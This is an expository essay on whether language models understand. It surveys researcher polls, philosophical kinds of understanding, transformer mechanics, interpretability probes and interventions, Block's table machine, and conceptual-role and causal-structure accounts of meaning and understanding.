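# Whether language models understand, and whether understanding comes in degrees

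## What it means to ask whether a language model understands

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers usually train it further to answer questions or carry out tasks, which produces systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand anything. They disagree partly about what the systems can do, but more about what understanding is, and therefore about which facts would settle the question.

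In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. One question was whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The published percentages cover only the 327 of 480 respondents who reported at least two recent publications with the Association for Computational Linguistics. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cited the result as a sign of stark divisions. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that could also learn from images or sensor data. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure understanding, so some respondents apparently believed that a model could gain an understanding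 from text that such tests could not measure.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Many complained that this made the questions harder, but no more than 5% called any of them ill-posed. The answers are now dated, and they concerned what some model could do in principle. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, that 29% of 303 researchers regarded the language systems of the time as intelligent. That result does not update the earlier answers, because the researchers were answering a different question.

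### Kinds of understanding

Some of the disagreement comes from running together different things that the word covers. Philosophers have names for the main ones, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out. Linguistic understanding is the grasp of what words and sentences mean. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so. Suppose a house burns down because of faulty wiring and the owner blames an arsonist. The owner may follow every word of the fire report, and so have linguistic understanding of it, while failing to understand why the house burnt down. Objectual understanding has a whole subject matter as its object, such as gravity, the American presidency or a board game. (People also say things like "John understands that he needs to meet Harold at two", but there "understands" often means little more than "knows".)

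The survey was about understanding language, but a student who relies on a chatbot for physics homework has more reason to care whether it understands physics. A model that understands one may not understand the other.

Explanatory and objectual understanding both rest on the idea that to understand something is to see how things are connected. Knowledge, by contrast, can come in isolated pieces. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding even a small event, such as a spilt cup of coffee, means linking it to something else, such as the knee that jolted the table. A student who has memorised many facts from a textbook may therefore know a great deal and understand very little. Linguistic abilities are connected in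 a similar way. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026).

Philosophers disagree about whether "seeing" a connection is an ability to answer questions about it, an internal state that mirrors it, or perhaps a conscious experience. They also disagree about where the connections lie. Some hold that a person who understands grasps logical relations among their own beliefs. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, hold that the person grasps relations in the world, such as the dependence of rust on moisture. The second disagreement matters especially for language models, because training on text supplies relations among sentences directly but relations among things only through what people have written about them.

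### Does this system understand this target?

The 2026 review article *Machine understanding*, by a group of psychologists, a philosopher and a computer scientist (Chen, Grimm and colleagues), offers a way to keep these disputes apart. It proposes that every question about machine understanding has the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target of understanding.

The question of whether S understands T requires a specific S and a specific T. S might be language models as a class, one version of a trained model, that model with internet access, or a model together with the person prompting it. One trained model's failure is weak evidence about the class. If a model succeeds only with a skilled prompter, the success may belong to the two together. T might be the meanings of words, English syntax, falling bodies or a particular patient in therapy.

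Evidence of understanding is also different from understanding itself. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark that shows why this matters. Each item gave a short argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. One argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, came close to human scores. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Someone who had taken the original score as evidence that BERT grasped the arguments could then withdraw that conclusion. But if the score were the understanding itself, BERT would have understood the original items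 and lost its understanding when the wording changed.

Chen and colleagues make the distinction precise with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of observed distances for particular times. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the items correctly and EQUATION 76%. LOOK-UP scores higher because its observed distances include the effect of air resistance, which the formula leaves out.

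Two scientists accept all of this and still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the test is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks that understanding depends on internal structure and that the score is only indirect evidence of it. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance that LOOK-UP's table at best implies. The two scientists could not resolve their disagreement by marking the same test further.

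The table has no entry for a fall of 2.5 seconds, so LOOK-UP returns nothing. EQUATION takes *g* as 9.8 metres per second squared and returns ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres. A patch could make LOOK-UP average the entries on either side, but it would still lack the relation between time and distance. If the table held about 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three (the values without air), the average would be 31.9 metres, more than a metre too far, because distance grows with the square of time. The formula also extends to cases that nobody has measured. Replacing 9.8 with 1.6, roughly the figure for the Moon, gives 5 metres for the same 2.5 seconds.

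The new question gives someone who thinks understanding consists in performance a reason to side with EQUATION, though a different reason from Dr Decode's. That person can also count success on new cases as part of the performance that matters.

The two scientists correspond to the framework's two core accounts. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. A standing difficulty is that the right internal state might have no effect on behavior. Most people would hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they constantly misapplied it. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in a pattern of performance, whatever produces it. The difficulty here is that any test is finite, so inferring a general ability from observed successes always goes beyond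 the data.

Either account can add requirements about history and experience. The history requirement can be illustrated by an image classifier that reliably labels certain pictures "class 949". We can tell that it has learnt about strawberries only if we know that its training pictures for that class showed strawberries. By this standard, LOOK-UP has a somewhat better claim to understanding, since its entries come from real falls on Earth, though what it understands might be correspondingly narrow. To illustrate the experience requirement, Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she has no idea yet what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't had the experiences that go with the word, not that she is misusing it. This requirement doesn't readily settle whether either of the two falling-body systems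 understands. Chen and colleagues endorse none of these options, but they allow that understanding may be deeper or shallower under each.

A language model is certainly not a LOOK-UP in the literal sense of a table of stored replies. Models memorise some passages word for word, but as Millière and Buckner report, they also produce text that was not in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. A more serious sceptical view is that a model is still not an EQUATION, because it fills in between remembered examples, as the patched table did, and fails when a task moves too far from anything familiar. Outward performance often cannot rule this out, which is one reason researchers look at what happens inside models.

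### How a language model works

Take the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". A competent model should continue with "are" and not with "is".

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each piece an identifying number. The model then replaces each identifying number with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values set during training. At this stage, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about money or a river.

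Attention brings in context from other tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The model then adds up the value vectors, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example "We were sitting on the river bank". The score between "river" and "bank" is high, so the output for "bank" contains a large share of the value vector of "river". In the cabinet sentence, attention can carry the subject's plural number from "keys" to the place where the verb must come.

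A model runs several such operations side by side, and each can specialise in a different relation between words. A further network then transforms each token's vector separately. Together these steps make up one layer. The version of BERT that researchers study most often has 12 layers, and larger models have many more. After the last layer, a text-generating model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a sentence, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

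All the values in the matrices come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives text, often trillions of words, and assigns a probability to each next token given the tokens before it, written *P*(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers. They also train many recent models to produce intermediate reasoning before answering.

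Some critics infer from the first stage of training that a language model merely predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. These critics overlook the later training and mistake the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, where the basic demands to survive and reproduce have led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows only that a simple goal can produce complex mechanisms, so one has to examine a given model to find out which mechanisms it contains.

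### Reading a model's internal states, and changing them

Researchers can record every number that a model computes, but the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a model's output. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. To look for grammatical number, researchers collect the vectors a model computes for many nouns, label each noun singular or plural, and train the probe to tell the two apart. A linear probe does this by multiplying each value in the vector by a learned weight and adding up the results. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied linear probes to BERT and could read the grammatical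 number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer.

That result doesn't show that the model uses the information. A vector can contain information that the rest of the model ignores, just as a car's paint shows its age without affecting the steering. A powerful enough classifier may also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the vector. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. This is one reason to keep probes simple. Even when a simple probe succeeds, though, it shows only that the information is in a convenient form, not that anything uses it.

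To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers deliberately change the model's internal activity and watch the output. Lasri and colleagues trained a probe for grammatical number, removed the part of each vector lying along the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. If the direction is *θ* and the vector is *r*, each round replaces *r* with *r* − (*θ*·*r* / ‖*θ*‖²)*θ* and leaves the part at right angles to *θ* unchanged. When BERT had to fill in verbs using the altered vectors, it became worse at choosing the right form. The interventions also showed that BERT relied on separate codes for number in nouns and verbs, although a single probe trained on both read number nearly perfectly, which could have suggested a shared code.

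Removing a direction from a network's vectors leaves some doubt about what it does, because damage can harm performance for many reasons. Reversing the direction gives stronger evidence if the behavior also reverses, since general damage would not produce such an orderly error. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) measured how strongly six language models, with 124 million to 32 billion adjustable values, preferred "are" and "were" to "is" and "was". In every model, a single direction in the vector of the last token before the verb governed this preference. Removing that direction made agreement worse. Flipping it made the models choose singular verbs for plural subjects and plural verbs for singular ones, even when they wrote freely.

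Together these experiments illustrate two conditions that philosophers commonly place on calling an internal state a representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* states them for language models. The state must carry information about a property, which probes test, and the system must use that information to perform its task, which interventions test. Machine-learning researchers often apply a very loose standard and call any internal state a representation. By that standard, Baker and colleagues observe, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Many philosophers add a third condition, that the state must have the function of carrying the information and can therefore be wrong.

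Probes can find only what researchers already thought to look for. Reading a model one neuron at a time is also difficult, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention one in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, gets around this by redescribing the model's activity. It takes a vector *h* from the model, expands it into a much longer list (32 times longer in their study), sets all but a few of the entries to zero, and reconstructs *h* approximately from the rest. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and the reconstruction. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable property or topic. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, which researchers call a feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov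 admit that it is still a matter of human judgement whether the features match the units the model actually uses.

Sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, revealed features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model write singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it write plural ones. Features for the singular had much less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results. Some of Pythia's features for plural nouns had no effect on the verb. These features carry information about number, so they meet the first condition for representation, but they fail the second for verb agreement.

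All this work has a narrow target, since a model can represent "keys" as plural, and use that to choose "are", without representing anything about locks. The same experiment matters for different reasons on the two core accounts. On a model-based account, representing the subject's number is part of understanding English syntax. On an ability-based account, the representation helps predict how the model will handle untested sentences, because a model could pass many agreement tests just by matching the verb to the nearest noun, which wrongly gives "is" when "cabinet" comes between "keys" and the verb. Behavioural experiments can also help to rule out this heuristic. Millière and Buckner describe models whose training text contained only subjects directly next to their verbs. These models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two.

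## Functional accounts: understanding as ability and role

On a functional account, understanding depends on what a system or its internal states do, whatever the system is made of. There are two kinds of functional account. On the ability-based kind, understanding depends on what the system does and what it would do if asked. The second kind is mainly about meaning. On this view, a word or thought means what it does because of its functional role, which is its pattern of causes, effects and inferential links within a system. A machine could satisfy the first kind of account and fail the second if it gave all the right replies with almost no processing between question and answer. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an imaginary machine of this kind.

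### Understanding as an ability

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing's subject was thought, but Chen and colleagues observe that anyone who equated understanding with passing such a test would have an ability-based account of understanding. Turing himself offered passing as a sufficient but not necessary condition for thinking, because a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and fail for that reason. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

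The test depends on its judges, who can be easy to fool. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, searched each message for key words and returned stock replies. If someone mentioned their father, the reply might be "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block uses this story to argue that whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its questioners are.

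In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that calling a performance intelligent describes the performer's capacities and habits, not a hidden cause. Similarly, calling glass brittle means that it breaks easily, not that some further event inside it makes it break. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use leads to a similar view of linguistic understanding. On this view, a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts, which requires no particular representation in the head.

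Explanatory understanding requires different abilities. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks focus on whether scientists can use a theory, which they consider intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as tiny moving particles can see that heating it in a closed container will make the particles hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. A student who can only put numbers into the gas law cannot see this. EQUATION, the imaginary program that computes how far objects fall, would also fail the criterion because it can only calculate with its formula.

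Alison Hills gives a more detailed list for understanding why something is so. If *p* is the thing to explain and *q* is the reason for it, a person who understands why *p* can treat *q* as the reason, and doesn't merely believe that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the six abilities that Hills thinks this involves. Suppose that a loaf failed to rise (*p*) because the baker mixed the yeast with nearly boiling water, which killed it (*q*). In a related case, the baker uses water straight from the fridge (*q*′) and the dough rises very slowly (*p*′). Someone who understands why the loaf failed can:

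1. follow another person's explanation that the hot water killed the yeast;
2. explain the failure in their own words;
3. conclude, from the information that the water was nearly boiling, that the loaf probably won't rise;
4. conclude, from the information that the water came from the fridge, that the dough will probably rise slowly;
5. give the hot water as the explanation when they learn that the loaf failed;
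6. give the cold water as the explanation when they learn that the dough is rising slowly.

Someone who had only memorised "the loaf failed because hot water killed the yeast" might manage the third and fifth. The fourth and sixth are harder to fake, because they require applying the connection between temperature and yeast to a case the sentence doesn't mention. On the most straightforward reading of Hills, a person who lacks any of the six does not understand why the loaf failed. She adds that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may call for further ones. In her view, memorising more facts would not replace these abilities, because a person could have the facts and still lack the judgement to form new true beliefs from them.

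None of the six abilities on the list requires a body, so a researcher can test a language model on all of them by asking it questions. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding: not know-how* that these are the same cognitive abilities that people use in ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical skills. If she is right, a language model's lack of physical practice puts it at no special disadvantage here.

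Christoph Kelp doubts that understanding requires using such abilities. He imagines a being who knows everything, including which propositions follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. This being seems to understand everything. A defender of the ability account can deny this by arguing that knowing all the propositions is not enough to understand them. They can also reply that the being has the abilities but never uses them, just as a fluent speaker who stays silent still knows the language. The second reply also fits language models, which compute nothing until someone sends them text.

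### From an answer to a mind

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics, assume that it will work as its maker designed it to, or treat it as a rational agent that will do whatever serves its goals, given what it believes. Dennett called the third the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program may know nothing about its code but can still predict that it will move its queen out of danger by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs and goals, and no deeper fact about its insides could show otherwise. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

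An interpretationist has to ask how reliable such predictions are. If a model says that hot water kills yeast but denies it when the question is reworded, an interpreter has trouble deciding which belief to attribute to it. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein raise this difficulty when they question whether models have stable beliefs.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also begin with everyday interpretation, but they treat a system's behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what constitutes one. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Their first premise is the simple observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly.

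Their second premise is that mental states are linked. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. If a system regularly gives right answers to many different questions about a subject, it has some knowledge of that subject, and whatever has knowledge also has beliefs. Answering a question is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. A system that can choose actions to reach its goals and answers to suit the questions can reason. So a system that can hold an ordinary conversation about Paris has beliefs and goals and can reason.

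In support of the first premise, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We attribute beliefs to our neighbours and our dogs but not to the pavement, and they would put our reliability at well over 99%. ELIZA is an awkward case for them, but they reply that it didn't fool people for long. A company vice-president who unknowingly exchanged messages with it replied "this is ridiculous" after it had sent four sentences.

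Cappelen and Dever also consider the possibility that we reliably detect people, and detect minds only because people have them. That skill would be little help with something that talks like a person but isn't one. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This is weak support, because in those cases the writer has already decided that the creature has a mind.

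The second premise is more vulnerable. It appeals to holism, the idea that mental states come in connected groups, so a system with one will have many. Cappelen and Dever defend it against an imaginary opponent, Adam, who accepts that the chatbot Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They accuse Adam of special pleading because he infers knowledge from correct answers when he deals with people. They add that if Claude knew nothing, its run of correct answers would look like a fluke.

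Correct answers can have explanations other than knowledge and luck. BERT scored near human level on the benchmark of short arguments by using cues in the wording, without grasping the arguments. It is harder to explain correct answers on many topics this way, and Cappelen and Dever do ask for a variety of questions. But the case for knowledge then depends largely on how broad the system's success is, and someone has to check that.

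Adam can also defend himself against the charge of special pleading. Understanding, belief and intention develop together in human beings, and we have long experience of finding them together, but we have no comparable experience of systems that learnt from text. Cappelen and Dever claim only that the links in their argument are reasonable to rely on unless contrary evidence turns up, but uncertainty accumulates over its four steps, from answering to action, then to intentions, goals and reasoning. If each step were 90% reliable given the one before, the whole chain would be about 66% reliable (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). They could reply that the states support one another, so that evidence of beliefs is also evidence of actions. That helps only if some evidence for the later states comes from outside the chain.

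The network matters less for understanding than for the other states, because the argument starts from the premise that ChatGPT understands questions. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that a reader who is convinced that a language model has no beliefs or goals can reason backwards through the network's links and conclude that it never understood the question.

### Block's table machine

Block first built the strongest behavioural account of intelligence he could. He left out the human judge, because programs like ELIZA can fool people. He also required only the capacity to respond, since a paralysed person may be intelligent but unable to reply. On the resulting account, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

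Block then described a machine that has this capacity. A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might base them on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the questioner then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour.

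Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". The machine could answer any question about the failed loaf, including the one about water from the fridge, but only because a programmer had thought of that question and written a reply. He compares it to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced its table, because its processing would be just as elementary.

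The example is a problem for anyone who identifies intelligence with actual and potential behaviour, since they would have to call the machine intelligent. Someone who thinks it also matters how a system produces its replies can deny that the machine is intelligent without requiring every intelligent system to work like a human. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their mental processes were quite unlike ours. The example also does little damage to Cappelen and Dever's view, because they use behaviour only as evidence. They make the same point about John Searle's Chinese Room, another imaginary case of fluent replies without understanding. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, they say, we have good evidence that he is the murderer, even though he may be innocent.

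Defenders of behavioural tests often point to the size of the table that Block's machine would need. Block uses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Stuart Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) instead defends the test by arguing that no memorising machine could pass it, because any conversation short enough for such a machine to fit in our universe would be too short to count as a Turing test.

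These two positions are compatible. Block may be right that sensible conversation does not amount to intelligence, but such conversation could still be good evidence of intelligence in a universe where nothing can hold a long conversation from memory alone.

To account for the size problem, Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this abandons the purely behavioural view, because it places a condition on the processing inside the machine.

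Another reply is to test the machine on new cases, where EQUATION could outperform LOOK-UP. This would expose any table that people could build, but not Block's, which by stipulation covers everything anyone could type in the hour. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One might look for signs of this by asking about events that happened after the programmers finished their work. Block answers that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know about them either.

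Language models are far too small to be tables of this kind, and they also produce new sentences. A model might have a trillion (10¹²) adjustable values, compared with the table's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A closer comparison is a hybrid machine that Block mentions, which combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thought people might be able to build one that conversed as well as most humans, who get bored and misread things. Finding out whether a particular model resembles this hybrid may require examining its internal mechanisms as well as talking to it.

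### Meaning as a role among other states

The second family of accounts starts from what happens between the question and the reply. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) borrow a physics example from Block. The equation *f* = *ma* does not quite define force, mass or acceleration, but it states how they are related. Most people can say very little about what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless. Conceptual role semantics generalises from such cases, holding that a word or thought gets its meaning from its relations to other thoughts and, in some versions, to perception and action.

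Gilbert Harman defended a version in which roles extend into the world. The role of someone's concept of a lemon includes the actual lemons that make them think of lemons and the lemons they reach for as a result. In a 1986 article, Block limited the role to what happens within the body, from incoming sensory signals to outgoing movements, and treated reference as a separate component of meaning. Philosophers call Harman's roles "long-armed" and Block's "short-armed".

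A text-only language model receives and produces only tokens. Its internal state for "lemon" may be linked to its states for "sour" and "squeeze" much as a cook's is, but tasting a lemon never triggers that state, and the state never leads to squeezing one. Millière and Buckner point out that even Block's version required roles that run from sensory inputs to behavioural outputs, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. A robot that combines a language model with a camera and an arm has a better claim to both.

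Inferentialists such as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold that meaning depends on which inferences are correct, and on speakers holding one another to them. They give the example of a parrot that has learnt to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot responds to the right things, but it does not conclude that they are coloured or rule out that they are green. A text-only model can draw those conclusions but cannot see anything red. This lack of perception is still a gap by inferentialist standards. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that inferentialism also requires links from perception into language, as when someone points and says "this is a cat", and from language to action.

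Piantadosi and Hill reply to critics who hold that a model trained only on text cannot have meanings, because it has no contact with the things its words refer to. They argue that reference matters less than these critics assume. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. Postage stamps exist, but they have no essential physical features. A country could issue stamps that are made of glass, that are too small to see, or that people buy and track entirely online. Roughly, a stamp is something we pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" is therefore tied to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it shifts when they do. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could use one to buy stamps.

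Text contains evidence of these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They think that to tell what a model means, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because its architecture, training text and training goal are not enough. They also accept that reference is part of the role of some words, and that models lack other parts of human meaning, such as knowledge of the goals and desires behind what people say. But an incomplete role can still give a word some meaning. "Water" meant something before anyone discovered that water was H₂O, and the discovery enriched that meaning.

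They are too quick, though, to credit a model with part of a role. On their view, a model that finds it probable that "postage stamps" are "affixed" to "letters" already has some important pieces of the role. But a mere association between words could produce this probability, without anything that works like an inference. Millière and Buckner likewise find it unclear whether correlations learnt by predicting tokens amount to the inferential and causal roles that Block had in mind. Researchers could get better evidence by altering the state that seems to stand for payment and checking whether the model's conclusions about stamps and bus tickets change accordingly.

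Conceptual role theory works most naturally for logical words. To mean *and* by a word is to be ready to move from A and B separately to "A and B", and from "A and B" back to either one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model means nothing even by "and", because meaningful words require intentions of a kind that models lack. The disagreement depends partly on whether the rules are about beliefs or sentences. A system without beliefs cannot follow rules about beliefs, but it could follow rules about grammatical sentences, which is what some conceptual role theorists take A and B to be.

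Conceptual role semantics also faces a long-standing objection from meaning holism, the idea that each word's meaning depends on the whole network. If so, a baker who learnt something new about yeast would mean something slightly different by "bread", "oven" and perhaps every other word, and no two people would ever mean quite the same thing. Defenders can reply that communication requires only similar roles. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore answered that we cannot compare two networks unless we already know which parts correspond, which requires knowing which parts have the same meaning.

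Work on word vectors gives the defenders some support. Piantadosi and Hill cite research that aligned the vectors of text-based models across languages and translated between the languages, with no prior information about which words matched. The relations among the words were enough to find the correspondences. But defenders who give this reply have to accept that sameness of meaning is a matter of degree.

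Truth conditions are a harder problem, because someone can know what follows from a sentence without knowing what would make it true. For example, if Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, then Pittsburgh is west of Princeton. The inference works just as well if we swap "east" and "west", so it cannot determine which direction either word refers to. Adding that the sun rises in the east and sets in the west doesn't settle this, because we could swap "rises" and "sets" too.

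Piantadosi and Hill think a speaker can determine what a word refers to by having the right relationships between concepts. This is plausible for "postage stamp" if we already know what letters and payments are, but it can't be how every word gets its reference. Harman's long-armed roles and Block's separate component for reference connect words to the world, which short-armed roles alone do not.

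### What each account would count as understanding

Suppose a model correctly explains why the loaf failed to rise. For Hills, understanding requires that it also get the cold-water case and similar cases right, and its internal states matter only as evidence of how it will handle such cases. An interpretationist would check whether attributing to the model the belief that very hot water kills yeast still predicts its answers when people reword the question or ask for a recipe.

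On the short-armed view, the model needs internal states for heat, yeast and rising that affect one another as a baker's thoughts do. A correct answer recited from a memorised sentence would not count. Harman would also look for connections to hot water itself, for instance in a system that reads a thermometer and waits for the water to cool before adding the yeast. An inferentialist like Brandom would want the model to be answerable for its explanation, giving reasons when challenged and taking the explanation back if those reasons prove bad.

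## Causal-structure accounts: understanding as an internal model of dependence

On a causal-structure account, understanding something means having an internal model of what depends on what in it. Someone who understands why a loaf failed to rise has a model in which the rising depends on the yeast and the yeast depends on the temperature of the water. Right answers are not enough on this view. Internal states that lead to one another as a baker's thoughts do are not enough either, unless they also match how dough behaves.

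### From small-scale models to "what if" questions

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal may carry in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out an action in the model before risking it in reality. Such a model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that reproduces the rise and fall of the sea at a harbour by adding up oscillations of different frequencies.

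A tide-predicting machine works well, but its operators set it from past records and cannot use it to work out what the tides would be if engineers dredged the harbour. Questions of this kind are central for the philosopher James Woodward. On his view, people who grasp why something happened can answer "what if things had been different?" questions, because they can anticipate how the result would change if the factors that explain it changed.

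Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, uses this what-if test to separate grasping a dependence from merely accepting that it exists. Suppose the gauges in a driver's old Volkswagen go dead and a mechanic blames the ignition switch. The driver now has an excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the failure, but no idea how it could. More claims like this might not help, just as a student can accept every step of a proof on a teacher's word and still not see why the theorem is true. The driver needs to be able to anticipate how "wiggling" one variable, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms put it, would change another.

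Even this driver can answer one what-if question, since he can infer that the gauges would have worked if the switch had. A reviewer raised this objection, and Grimm is sympathetic to it. The objection suggests that the test measures how much someone grasps, rather than simply dividing people into those who understand and those who don't.

The what-if test, much like Hills's list, tests an ability. A causal-structure account adds that the ability should rest on an internal model of what depends on what. Block's table machine could answer any what-if question that fits into an hour's conversation and still have no model of cars or tides. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm compares the required representation to a "mobile" map. Each point on the map is a variable, and arrows show which variables depend on which. Changing one variable's value changes the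 values further along the arrows, and a mind that understands has to follow those changes through.

Jonathan Kvanvig also thinks that understanding consists in grasping connections, but for him the connections are between pieces of information a person believes. The beliefs must be true, but the person can have acquired them by luck. Suppose a reader happens to pick up the one accurate history of the Comanches when every other book within reach is full of errors. Kvanvig says this reader can understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Grimm replies that we would hesitate to say this if the reader had just read and believed twenty other books, all of them false. The disagreement applies to language models because they learn from accurate and inaccurate text together. For Kvanvig, an accurate internal model of the subject could be enough. Grimm would also want to know how easily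 training could have produced a false one.

The dependencies on Grimm's map belong to the target, such as the weather or a car. The system that contains the map has its own causal structure, made up of neurons or learned weights. John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A visitor with a good map of Midtown Manhattan understands the streets (the object) by means of the map (the vehicle). A car engine has plenty of causal structure but no understanding, because its parts don't represent anything. John Searle's claim that understanding requires the brain's "causal powers" is a different kind of account, because it also concerns the system. The two structures still have to be connected. For a system to use its model of the weather, a change in the state that stands for air pressure must cause a change in the state that stands for storms.

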